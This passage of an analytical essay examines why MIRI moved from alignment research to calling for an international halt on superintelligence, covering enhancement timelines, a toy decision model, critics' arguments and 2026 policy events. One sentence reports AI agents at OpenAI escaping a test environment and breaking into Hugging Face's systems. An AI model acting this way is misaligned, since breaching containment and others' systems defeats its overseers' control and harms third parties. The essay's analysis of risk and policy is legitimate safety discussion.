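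Editing of human embryos has so far had much smaller aims. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reported in June that researchers had edited embryos at the single-cell stage. In September, Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, described a New York company, Origin Genomics, that is testing a way to repair disease-causing genes and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. Correcting one faulty gene is far easier than altering many genes that each have a slight effect. According to the advocate, the main missing step is a reliable way to turn an edited stem cell into an embryo, and one promising project had stalled for lack of $4 million to test its method on primates.

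Whole-brain emulation needs different advances. Researchers have to record what neurons do in a living brain, map how they connect, and build a computer model that reproduces the brain's behavior through the same internal processes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on this. It found that nobody had yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Mapping has progressed further, with the cost per neuron falling from about $16,500 for the first worm mapped to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish.

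The best brain models are still crude. In 2024 a group at Berkeley used the full wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, to reproduce parts of its feeding and grooming, but kept most of the simulated neurons silent. Researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, but had to guess the connections from a coarse MRI scan. Their model needed 14,000 GPUs and ran at 1/120 of normal speed.

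Max Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) gives an optimistic schedule for going further. He expects an accurate emulation of a brain the size of a fly's in three to eight years, a mouse brain in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows that the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it would not be a copy of any particular scientist.

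*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) raises a more serious problem for MIRI's purpose. Most current models leave out the processes by which a brain changes as it learns. An emulation built on such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories and so could not carry out years of research. The rules for how connections change are hard to discover because the sharpest imaging methods destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch the same connections over days.

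The same essay estimates that one emulation running at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. Under MIRI's draft treaty, people could run that many only in a monitored facility. Running the fifty researchers in Yudkowsky's old example of a pivotal act, even at normal speed, would take about a million chips at the essay's central figure of 20,000 each.

### How long the halt would have to last

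The advocate of gene editing thought the technology for producing healthy "supergeniuses" was perhaps five to eight years away. If this is right, parents use it immediately, and the children are ready for research at 20 to 25, the halt must last at least 25 years and perhaps 33. If it began in 2027, the first enhanced researchers would start work between 2052 and 2060.

This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out pregnancy, any wait to see whether the first children are healthy, and the alignment research itself. If that research took another 10 to 20 years, the halt would last 35 to 53 years. Faster biotechnology would shorten the halt only a little, since childhood takes up most of the time. Even if the technology were ready today, the halt would have to last 20 to 25 years before anyone enhanced could begin the research.

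| Route | Position in late 2026 | Earliest start for enhanced researchers, if a halt began in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Possible, but with small gains per generation | About 2047 to 2052, for slightly enhanced people |
| Gene-edited children | Research on embryos, aimed at disease | 2052 to 2060, if the advocate is right |
| Gene-edited adults | No demonstrated gain in intelligence | As soon as it works, with no reliable date |
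| Whole-brain emulation | Partial models of small animals' brains | Late 2040s on Schons's optimistic estimate, possibly the 2090s |

Yudkowsky may not expect to get that long. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wrote in the discussion under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that, as he understood Yudkowsky's present view, the best hope was to delay superintelligence by "maybe up to an extra decade or two". After that, people would still need another plan. A delay of 10 to 20 years would fall 5 to 23 years short of the 25 to 33 years needed.

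The direct comparison is a little unfair, because Byrnes's extra years begin when superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, whereas work on enhancement could begin now. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about AI, recommends one called *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, a delay of 10 to 20 years would push it to between 2040 and 2050. The first gene-edited researchers would come of age 2 to 20 years too late, and they would still need time to do their research.

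Byrnes was reporting someone else's view, but Yudkowsky's own remarks are consistent with it. In the interview after his TIME article, he doubted that genetically engineered humans would arrive in time to help, though he did not rule it out. The advocate of gene editing gave the same reason for looking into enhancing adults, which would avoid the wait for children to grow up. The plan therefore needs either a halt as long as MIRI's governance team has in mind, potentially decades, or a way to enhance adults that nobody has yet demonstrated.

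### More geniuses might build AI faster

Byrnes also doubted that enhancement would help even if it came in time. Most of the world's existing geniuses do not work on alignment, and he thinks they have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. His starting assumption is that more geniuses would speed up all research and bring humanity to the same disaster sooner. He described his comment as roughly three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy.

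Byrnes considered several reasons why enhancement might do better than this. One was that people of middling brilliance may be clever enough to advance AI but not clever enough to see that they shouldn't, and that enhancement would carry them past that point. He saw little sign of this in the people he knew of, because their intelligence seemed largely independent of their judgment about AI. Another was that cleverer executives and politicians might make better decisions. But he thought there would be too few geniuses to change who holds power, since many people smarter than today's leaders already fail to replace them.

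He had more sympathy for selecting embryos for personality as well as intelligence, though he noted that the science for this does not yet exist. In December 2025 he added that, even if parents could choose a child's personality, he saw no reason to expect them to favour truth-seeking children who would reduce the risk over children who would grow up to run AI companies.

MIRI's best reply is that its plan has governments stop frontier AI development before the geniuses grow up, so they could not simply join the race. This order weakens Byrnes's objection, but the halt would be harder to enforce, because a genius who broke the rules might find a way to build a dangerous AI with far fewer chips than the treaty's drafters had expected. A larger enhancement programme would mean more geniuses to restrain, including any who had no interest in alignment.

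### Enhanced people could seize power

A small group of unusually intelligent people who alone understood how to build a superintelligence would be well placed to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares call this worry "entirely reasonable" in the supplement. They think the problem is manageable if the people are visibly altruistic to begin with, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in an institution with good incentives. They add that managing it would be much easier than controlling an AI whose mind nobody understands.

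Their conditions suit enhancing adults better than enhancing children. An institution can look for altruistic adults before enhancing them, but it cannot observe the character of a child who has not been born. It could choose the most altruistic of the enhanced children once they grew up, but the rest would be just as intelligent and outside the institution. Raising intelligence slowly would also add decades to the halt with each step if every step required a new generation.

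### Emulations could get out of control

The claim that enhanced humans would remain recognisably human is weakest for uploads. A biological genius still needs sleep and decades to raise children, whereas an emulated person could make many copies of himself, think faster than any living person and edit his own mind. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that he would be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. The essay nevertheless concludes the risk would probably be worth taking, given the danger from AI.

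Others have argued that even a kind person who had such power for what felt like millions of years might destroy the world by accident. One proposed safeguard is to upload many people with different values and enhance them all gradually, so that none gets far ahead. Critics reply that ordinary people would struggle to supervise the group once it was smarter than they were.

The essay's main complaint is that researchers would learn to copy some of the brain's abilities long before they could emulate a whole person, and AI developers could use those partial results. Researchers might also use machine learning to fill in whatever they could not measure. The resulting emulation might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually become something else, and each gap filled this way would weaken the reason for trusting an emulation over an AI. A halt would make it harder for companies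 to exploit partial results, but it would have to cover neuroscience as well as computing.

### A goal in itself or a means to alignment

Some critics suspect that enhancement is Yudkowsky and Soares's real goal. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses them of using concern about AI safety to hide a plan for replacing humanity with posthumans. As evidence, it quotes Yudkowsky telling Faggella that he would sacrifice humanity if this were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that care about one another and have fun. Yudkowsky added that people do not face that choice. The article also quotes another conversation, in which he wondered whether having ordinary children would be ethical once people could have transhuman ones.

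These remarks are good evidence that he values enhancement for its own sake. In the supplement, he and Soares also say that modest enhancement seems a "net-positive technology on its own terms", so they would probably favour it even if AI posed no danger. But they include it in the plan as a way to solve alignment. They ask for people just intelligent enough to do that, and would give enhancement lower priority if another route looked better. Truthdig also claims that they want superintelligence as quickly as possible, which is hard to reconcile with a plan that postpones it for at least a generation.

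Their treatment of people who reject enhancement is more informative. In the supplement, they offer to work with anyone who wants to shut down frontier AI development, and to argue afterwards about whether enhancement should be illegal or subsidised. People who mainly wanted enhancement would be unlikely to risk a ban on it to get a halt to AI.

Truthdig wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, so its readers could support the halt Yudkowsky and Soares propose until someone proposes ending it. If those readers then succeeded in prohibiting human enhancement too, Yudkowsky and Soares would have their halt but would lose what they consider the most promising way out of it.

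## The view that MIRI thought a halt could not work

MIRI now wants governments to hold back superintelligence for what may be decades, but it spent most of the previous two decades working on alignment. Its own explanation, stated most clearly in its January 2024 strategy update, is that a halt had seemed less feasible. MIRI wrote that an international agreement would be so obviously hard to pass and enforce that, until recently, it had "much more hope in finding some AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation". This fits the plan to use a task AI for a pivotal act. MIRI added that it had held this hope despite how little technical progress there had been, so it was not claiming that alignment had looked promising.

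MIRI then named two beliefs that had changed. It had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hope in political action because its public communications had been moderately successful. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, gave subscribers the same two reasons but qualified the second, saying that MIRI had become more hopeful about agreements between governments, "relatively speaking".

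If this account is right, people at MIRI should favour a halt only for as long as they think alignment will come too late. The commenter under the 2024 update said he would be much less keen on government intervention without that premise. He was almost certainly Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, because he wrote as one of the people deciding what MIRI tells policymakers. In the same discussion, he said he would prefer the older plan if it were easy to use AI for concrete tasks such as building nanotechnology, and hard only to give an AI the whole of what humanity would want. He would then want people to use AI to stop anyone else from destroying the world, and he would not give up any of that plan's chance of success to make the United States and the European Union more likely to agree to monitor large computing clusters.

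These remarks are the most direct support for the feasibility explanation, because they come from someone who backs the halt and says what would change his mind. But they describe one employee's view in 2024 and are much weaker evidence of what Yudkowsky and Soares were considering ten years earlier.

### Less hope in alignment

MIRI lost confidence in its own research first. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that he had hoped the confidential programme begun in 2017 would find new foundations for an AI that people could align. The aim was to do this without relying on gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks through many small automatic adjustments. By December 2020, neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work.

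Soares could not say why the research had "largely failed". MIRI might have carried it out badly, the subject might be too hard, or the theory behind it might be wrong. But he thought the whole field was working to a deadline, so researchers should drop a line of work that was going too slowly, even if it might have succeeded eventually. Money does not seem to have been the problem. MIRI expected to spend just over $7.4 million in 2020, nearly four times its 2017 figure, although moving staff during the pandemic accounted for part of the increase.

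MIRI's leaders also did not think that other researchers were closer to an answer, and they remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the proposals they had seen. They said they might house several approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry ideas from the old programme into later plans. All of these options involved more alignment research. MIRI had just given up on its best idea and saw little promise in other researchers' ideas, yet it did not mention a halt among its options. If the feasibility explanation is right, MIRI must have thought a halt was a very poor prospect.

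MIRI's outlook got worse over the next two years. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". On 1 April 2022 he announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy for MIRI, though the April Fools' Day date left some readers unsure how seriously to take the post. MIRI later said that in this period it thought most alignment researchers were either working on questions that didn't address the main difficulty or assuming that difficulty away. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee giving a personal opinion called MIRI's own research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" but said that it had produced essentially nothing.

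GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, but the evidence suggests that these systems did not make MIRI expect AGI much sooner. In the autumn 2023 staff poll, the median forecast was 9 years and the mean 14.6, which correspond to about 2032 and 2038. The mean is higher partly because one researcher answered 52 years, while most answered less than ten. According to Bensinger, various people at MIRI had moved their median forecasts to between 2030 and 2040 by the end of 2017, and had not changed them much since. The expected date had stayed roughly the same, but the time left had shrunk from 13–23 years in 2017 to 7–17 years in 2023, and MIRI had achieved little in between.

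The new systems also made it more plausible to some of the staff that people could build a world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. That was bad news for anyone who hoped to replace gradient descent with something easier to understand, because developers might reach dangerous systems without a replacement.

Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have had different reasons for their pessimism. Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that he no longer believed civilization as it stands would solve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because its institutions cannot tell real alignment research from bogus work. Soares has written that he thinks of alignment as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, perhaps somewhat trickier than most. He lost hope because almost nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts, and he did not expect most people to see the need until it was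 too late. More time would help a good deal with the problem Soares described, but much less with the one Yudkowsky described.

### More hope in governments

MIRI's evidence for its second change of belief is the public reaction in 2023. An interview with Yudkowsky on the podcast Bankless in February drew a better response than MIRI had expected. His TIME article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week, and it led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

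In December, senators invited Bourgon and fifteen others to a forum on "doomsday scenarios". Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened it by asking each of them for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

All of this shows that people were paying attention, but not that they were willing to stop. The company heads who signed the statement kept building larger models, and the senators at the forum were gathering opinions. MIRI wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. In its communications strategy that May, MIRI called persuading governments "the most viable path" and warned that it would not be easy. Bensinger called MIRI's plan a "massive longshot" and did not want humanity to rely on it alone.

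Bensinger also argued that a halt, however unlikely, would require less than alignment. He was replying to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States government to take charge of building superintelligence and stay ahead of China. Bensinger compared Aschenbrenner's plan to opening a thirty-digit combination lock, because a large bureaucracy would have to make several scientific breakthroughs in a slow-moving field, perhaps within months, and get every detail right. A halt requires governments to ban something, which they do all the time, often by copying one another's laws. They could also ban somewhat too much without ruining the plan.

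Matt Reardon, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought Aschenbrenner would reply that a plan that begins by getting everyone to agree with you is usually terrible. He expected Aschenbrenner to argue that computer chips and algorithms would keep improving during a halt, so even a small lapse in enforcement could quickly end in catastrophe. He also expected him to say that people who spend their effort on an agreement that never comes would lose the chance to make governments a little more careful.

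Bensinger's comparison is persuasive about how hard alignment would be in a race. It is less persuasive about whether rival powers would agree to a ban and keep it for decades, which is where Reardon's objection is strongest. The comparison also raises a problem for the feasibility explanation. Bensinger did appeal to the public mood, writing that there was already a lot of energy behind a "no". But governments were banning things long before 2023, so MIRI could have made that part of the argument earlier.

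### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model shows what a change in these two beliefs can and cannot explain. None of its numbers come from MIRI. Let *a* be the probability that alignment research leads to a good future if nobody halts AI development, and *h* the probability that seeking a halt leads to one. Suppose a good future is worth 1 however people get there, and extinction is worth 0. Seeking a halt is then better when *h* is greater than *a*.

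If alignment's chance of success (*a*) is 0.20 and a halt's (*h*) is 0.02, alignment is ten times as likely to work. If *a* falls to 0.01 and *h* stays the same, a halt becomes twice as likely to work as alignment, though it would still fail 98 times out of 100. A group could therefore go from ignoring a halt to campaigning for one even if its view of the politics had not changed.

A group's values affect the choice when it does not value the two good futures equally. A halt postpones superintelligence and might prevent it forever. Suppose a group discounts the future by 1% a year and expects a halt to last 50 years. A good future after the halt is then worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, of the same future now. Suppose also that a successful halt has only an even chance of ever leading to a safe superintelligence, and that the group values a good future without one at 0.2. Before discounting, a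 successful halt is then worth an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If *V* is the worth of a successful halt, the group should choose the halt when *h* × *V* is greater than *a*.

| What the group cares about | *V* | With *h* = 0.02, the halt wins once *a* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching any good future | 1 | 0.020 |
| Reaching it soon | 0.61 | 0.012 |
| Reaching one with superintelligence | 0.60 | 0.012 |
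| Both speed and superintelligence | 0.36 | 0.007 |

Once *a* falls to 0.01, a group with the values in any of the first three rows wants a halt. A group that cares about both speed and superintelligence still prefers alignment, because it values the halt at only 0.02 × 0.36, or about 0.007. It would switch to wanting a halt if *h* rose to 0.03, or if *a* fell a little further. The change in its estimates would cause the switch, at a point that depends on its values.

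With the starting figures of 0.20 and 0.02, every group in the table chooses alignment, whatever its values. The first and last groups choose differently only when *h* is larger than *a* but less than about 2.75 times as large. MIRI says it used to have much more hope in alignment, which implies that *h* was well below *a* and that its values made no difference to the choice at that time. They are more likely to have mattered in 2021 and 2022, when its hope in alignment was collapsing. With *h* at 0.02, the first group would have called for a halt as soon as *a* dropped below 0.02, while the last would have waited until *a* dropped below 0.007. So even if the feasibility explanation is right about the earlier years, MIRI's values could have delayed its change of policy.

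The probabilities *a* and *h* are linked, although the model treats them as separate. For a halt to lead to a good future with superintelligence, governments must agree to it and keep it in force, and someone must use the time to solve alignment. If those steps have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, *h* is 0.02. If alignment turns out to be so hard that the last probability falls twentyfold, as *a* did, *h* drops to 0.001. Alignment research without a halt is then again more likely to succeed, at 0.01, though both are close to hopeless. This is why Yudkowsky's version of the plan relies on human enhancement.

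The LessWrong writer Seth Herd wrote in *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* that the choice depends on how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, people must shut AI development down or probably die, and if it is easier, they should mainly work on alignment. A reader replied in *Seth Herd's Shortform* that this leaves out what governments would do. The reader said that people who think disaster is likely may still expect governments to make it more likely, while others may want governments to end the race even though they think the risk is moderate.

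Wei Dai is close to the second case. In the discussion of MIRI's 2024 update, he put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about 50%, and the chance of doom even if alignment succeeds at about 50%, defining doom as any future that loses most of its potential value. Together these estimates imply about a 25% chance of a good outcome, far higher than MIRI's staff would have said. Dai thought the risk was more than enough to justify something like a pause.

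Herd recommended both working hard on alignment and slowing AI down as far as possible, because he did not think a full shutdown was really an option. A small charity has a further reason not to compare *a* and *h* directly. Its choice depends on how much its work would raise each of them, and MIRI might do more good by improving a worse plan that few others are working on. However, MIRI's stated reasoning was mostly about which plan was more likely to succeed.

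### Which belief moved more

MIRI has not put figures on its hope in alignment or in a halt, so only the direction and rough size of the changes are clear. Its hope in alignment seems to have fallen more than its hope in a halt has risen. Alignment had been its main plan for about twenty years, but by 2024 MIRI thought it was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its hope in a halt went from very low to slightly less low. MIRI wrote that the situation looked "a little less bleak" than it had a year earlier.

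The larger change did not produce the new policy by itself. Most of it had happened by the end of 2022, when MIRI's leaders were already close to despair but MIRI had not yet adopted a halt as its policy. The obvious candidate for the other cause is the public reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. This is consistent with the model, because if *h* is close enough to zero, *a* can fall to a tiny value and still exceed *h*, and a small rise in *h* is then enough to change the choice.

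Yudkowsky called for a halt in TIME on 29 March 2023. The response to the article, the statement on extinction and the Senate forum all came later, so they cannot have been his reasons for writing it. He had some early encouragement, as the article mentions that people outside the field often reacted sensibly when they first heard about the danger. But he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal, so the loss of other options was probably his main reason for making it. The later events matter more for MIRI as an organization, which had to decide whether to hire communications staff and shift its priorities from research to policy.

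### Whether 2026 supports the new hope

Political events in 2026 partly tested MIRI's second change of belief. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" and asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop technical and legal tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and stressed that the signatories were asking for mechanisms to use later, not a change of pace now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the mood as a "historic tipping point" but noted that no company could risk slowing down alone.

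The government had by then shown that it could hold back individual models, which few people would have predicted in 2020. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, as Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. But in each case officials restricted access to a model that a company had already trained, whereas a halt would have to prevent the training.

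By September some company leaders sounded much more like MIRI on alignment. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month, other major developers backed an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress. Policymakers did not follow them, and White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, described governments around the world as still stuck on how to balance safety with innovation.

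Amodei proposed legislation in a second essay that November. It would include outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do. In terms of the model, he thinks *a* is high enough to be worth raising. The wait he proposes is very short by MIRI's standards, at most about a hundredth of the minimum of 25 years needed for the plan for gene-edited researchers. Even so, his proposals had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

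One bill in Congress goes as far as MIRI's proposal and, unlike MIRI's halt, would make the ban on superintelligence permanent. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a superintelligence. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies would have to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence anywhere in the world.

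The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Trump has also resisted calls for more oversight.

MIRI was therefore right that political action was becoming more likely, but most of what has gained support is closer to its fallback, the "off switch", than to its main goal. The tools that the July signatories want, and the power to block training that Amodei wants, would make up much of that switch. The United States has not enacted either, and these proposals do not commit China to anything.

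These events also bear on whether a halt was feasible before 2023. Axios traced the momentum of July 2026 to unsettling leaps in AI capabilities that summer. If people consider a halt only after seeing frightening systems, a campaign in 2010 or 2015 would probably have failed, and MIRI's low estimate was reasonable. But MIRI had done little to test that estimate. By its own account, it had aimed its earlier outreach mostly at technical audiences, and the public and policymakers were more receptive in 2023 than it had expected.

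## The view that transhumanist values held MIRI back

MIRI may have done little to test its low estimate of a halt's chances because it did not want a halt to work. It had hoped for a superintelligence since its founding, and people rarely search hard for ways to stop something they look forward to. Several critics have argued that MIRI's hopes shape its actions, but most of them set out to show that the hopes are dangerous or wrong, which would not prove that the hopes kept MIRI from seeking a halt.

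### What the critics claim

The philosopher and historian Émile Torres spent years in the movement to reduce the risk of human extinction, and later turned against it. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres explained at a Truthdig event in 2023 that Extropians were the first organised transhumanists, in the early 1990s. Singularitarians emphasise self-improving AI, and modern Cosmists want to settle space and re-engineer it. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do the most good, and longtermists think the value of present actions depends almost entirely on their effects in the far future. Yudkowsky has ties to several of these movements, and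 was on the Extropians' mailing list as a teenager.

Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the drive to build AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the people building AGI use the language of safety to evade accountability. Torres adds in an encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, that the race to build AGI grew out of the TESCREAL movements. A Salon article (2024) argues that the people who warn of extinction did more than anyone to start the race, because they popularised the idea of AGI and many of them went to work for the leading companies.

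These claims concern where MIRI's values came from, whether they are good, and what they led to. None of them establishes why MIRI preferred alignment research to a halt. An organisation can help start a race without meaning to, and admirable values can lead it to adopt a bad plan, as when a doctor eager to cure patients gives them an untested drug.

Torres comes closer to a claim about motive in the Truthdig review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which describes an anti-human worldview that "underlies and motivates" Yudkowsky and Soares's pleas to stop. But this claim is about why they want a halt now, while the values explanation is about why they did not want one before. Torres bases the claim on a distinction between "terminal extinction", in which the human species dies out, and "final extinction", in which it does so without leaving posthuman descendants. Torres thinks Yudkowsky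 and Soares object only to final extinction, and quotes Yudkowsky telling the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he did not mind being replaced by a better organism, only by one that "won't be better". That is strong evidence about what Yudkowsky values, but weaker evidence that he is indifferent to living people, because he also said in his interview with Faggella that worthy successors "will not kill us", as quoted in All Israel News' *Prominent transhumanist on Artificial General Intelligence*.

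The science writer Adam Becker comes closer to explaining how transhumanist values could have held MIRI back. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) reviews Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, which opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for perfect health, immortality and a life better than a mansion with robot servants. Becker calls the outlook he finds in Silicon Valley an "ideology of technological salvation". Its followers think that if they align the AI and avert the apocalypse, technology will take care of everything else. Becker argues that people see the full range of their political choices only when they accept physical limits. On this account, someone who expects a single invention to end death and scarcity has good reason to work on that invention and little reason to study treaties.

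Becker also reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for The Atlantic, in "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". In a later conversation with Karpf, in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, he mostly criticized the quality of the argument. He and Karpf thought Yudkowsky and Soares never properly define intelligence and are bad at forecasting. If they are right, the case for a halt is weaker, but that wouldn't help explain why MIRI waited until 2023 to make it.

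### What shared values can explain

Torres said at the event that TESCREAL contains two schools of thought, which agree about the future they want. Accelerationists, who want to build AGI quickly, think it is unlikely to kill everyone. "Doomers", of whom Yudkowsky is Torres's main example, think it is likely to. If this is right, one school wants to speed up and the other wants to stop because they estimate the danger differently, not because of the values they share.

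Critics connect the same values with opposite policies. Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* raises the concern that believers in TESCREAL will go too far to prevent AGI, and cites Yudkowsky's piece in TIME as an example. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label reveals anything about the people it covers. It reveals little about their views on AI policy, since it covers both those who are racing to build a superintelligence and those who would bomb a data centre to prevent one.

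Shared values can still explain what MIRI and the accelerationists had in common. Before 2023, they disagreed about the danger of superintelligence, but both planned for a world in which someone builds it.

Gebru described a cycle in which people who feared a dangerous machine responded by building another one. Wealthy backers, including Elon Musk, funded DeepMind to build AGI. After Google bought it, some of the same people became alarmed and founded OpenAI to build AGI more safely, and some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic. MIRI never became a large AI developer, but its plans up to 2022 also relied on building a safe AI as the answer to an unsafe one. It broke with this pattern in 2023, when Yudkowsky called for a moratorium with no exceptions.

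### Which values would stand in the way

Longtermism is a poor candidate for the value that held MIRI back, although critics often name it. Suppose a good future would last a billion years, and a halt would delay it by 50. The delay would lose 0.000005% of the total. If the halt also raised the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point, the gain would be 200,000 times the loss. A consistent longtermist should therefore be unusually patient. Such a person would worry instead about a halt that never ends. If a good future depends on superintelligence, one extra percentage point of risk that humanity never builds it would cancel the whole gain.

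The explanation works better for transhumanists of the kind Becker describes, who want people alive today to escape ageing and death. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly three billion people whom a friendly superintelligence might have saved would die during a 50-year halt. Someone who cares mainly about those people, or about his own survival, has a strong reason to dislike even a temporary halt.

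MIRI's values could have held it back either because it feared that a halt would become permanent or because it wanted the benefits soon. Its footnote about an "enormous tragedy" shows that it has worried about permanence. But its present policy suggests that neither concern is decisive. Its governance team has drafted a treaty that would be hard to end, and Yudkowsky, who was born in 1979, supports a plan under which the first gene-edited researchers would start work when he was in his seventies or early eighties.

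### The plan of 2000

The best evidence for the view that transhumanist values held MIRI back is its founding plan to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. The mission statement it adopted in 2000 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

Yudkowsky's interest in the subject went back even further. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* quotes what he wrote about himself at 17: "I have an intelligence enhancement which is a net evolutionary disadvantage". According to Truthdig, he predicted in 1996 that the singularity, when computers overtake human intelligence, would come in 2021, and soon changed the date to 2025. In the early 2000s he expected his own institute to build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010".

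MIRI set out to build AI and discovered the danger while trying to do so. It then kept the goal and made safety a condition of reaching it. An organisation that began by studying the danger might have compared several remedies, including not building AI.

*The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) describes Torres reading the books of Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularised the singularity, around 2006. Kurzweil gave a planet in Earth's position a "better than even chance" of surviving its most powerful technologies and thought this was optimistic. Torres, who did not yet want the singularity, was horrified and first thought that perhaps people should not develop these technologies. Yudkowsky, by contrast, already wanted the singularity when he recognised the danger, and he responded by looking for a safe way to build it.

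The reply is that this plan depended on the factual belief that greater intelligence brings greater morality. If this were true, nearly anyone should want a superintelligence soon, even people with no interest in living forever, because it would be kinder than any human ruler and better at relieving suffering. Nobody would need to make it safe, and a halt would only prolong the harm it could prevent.

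By about 2003 Yudkowsky had decided that he was, in MIRI's words, "completely wrong" about this, but his hopes for the future did not change. MIRI turned to alignment because of his new belief, since hopes that stayed the same could not by themselves have caused the change.

The word "Friendly" in the mission statement is another sign that the change was gradual, since the founders would not have needed it if they had fully trusted intelligence to produce morality. Even Torres, a critic of Yudkowsky, wrote in Truthdig that Yudkowsky became more anxious in the early 2000s about how the singularity would turn out.

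### How far 2003 resembles 2023

In both years MIRI changed its plan after changing its mind about a factual question, while still hoping for a good superintelligence. This is evidence that its strategy follows its beliefs. An organisation that wanted a superintelligence whatever the consequences would have ignored the 2003 discovery, as many AI developers did for years afterwards.

But the change in 2003 required MIRI to give up little. It was still working towards the same machine, and its role had become more important because hardly anyone else was trying to make such a machine safe. The change in 2023 meant asking the world to postpone the machine, possibly for decades. People can easily give up a belief when the new one still lets them work towards what they want, so the earlier episode does not show how MIRI would have treated evidence for a halt.

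The two discoveries also concerned different questions. In 2003 Yudkowsky changed his mind about what a superintelligence would do if its makers took no special care. The other question was whether anyone should try to build one at all, and MIRI's plans kept assuming that someone should for nearly twenty more years. The values explanation is about those years. The change in 2003 rules out a crude version of it, in which MIRI wanted superintelligence so much that no argument could affect its plans, but not a version in which MIRI's wishes affected which arguments it looked for.

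### How a wish can become a belief

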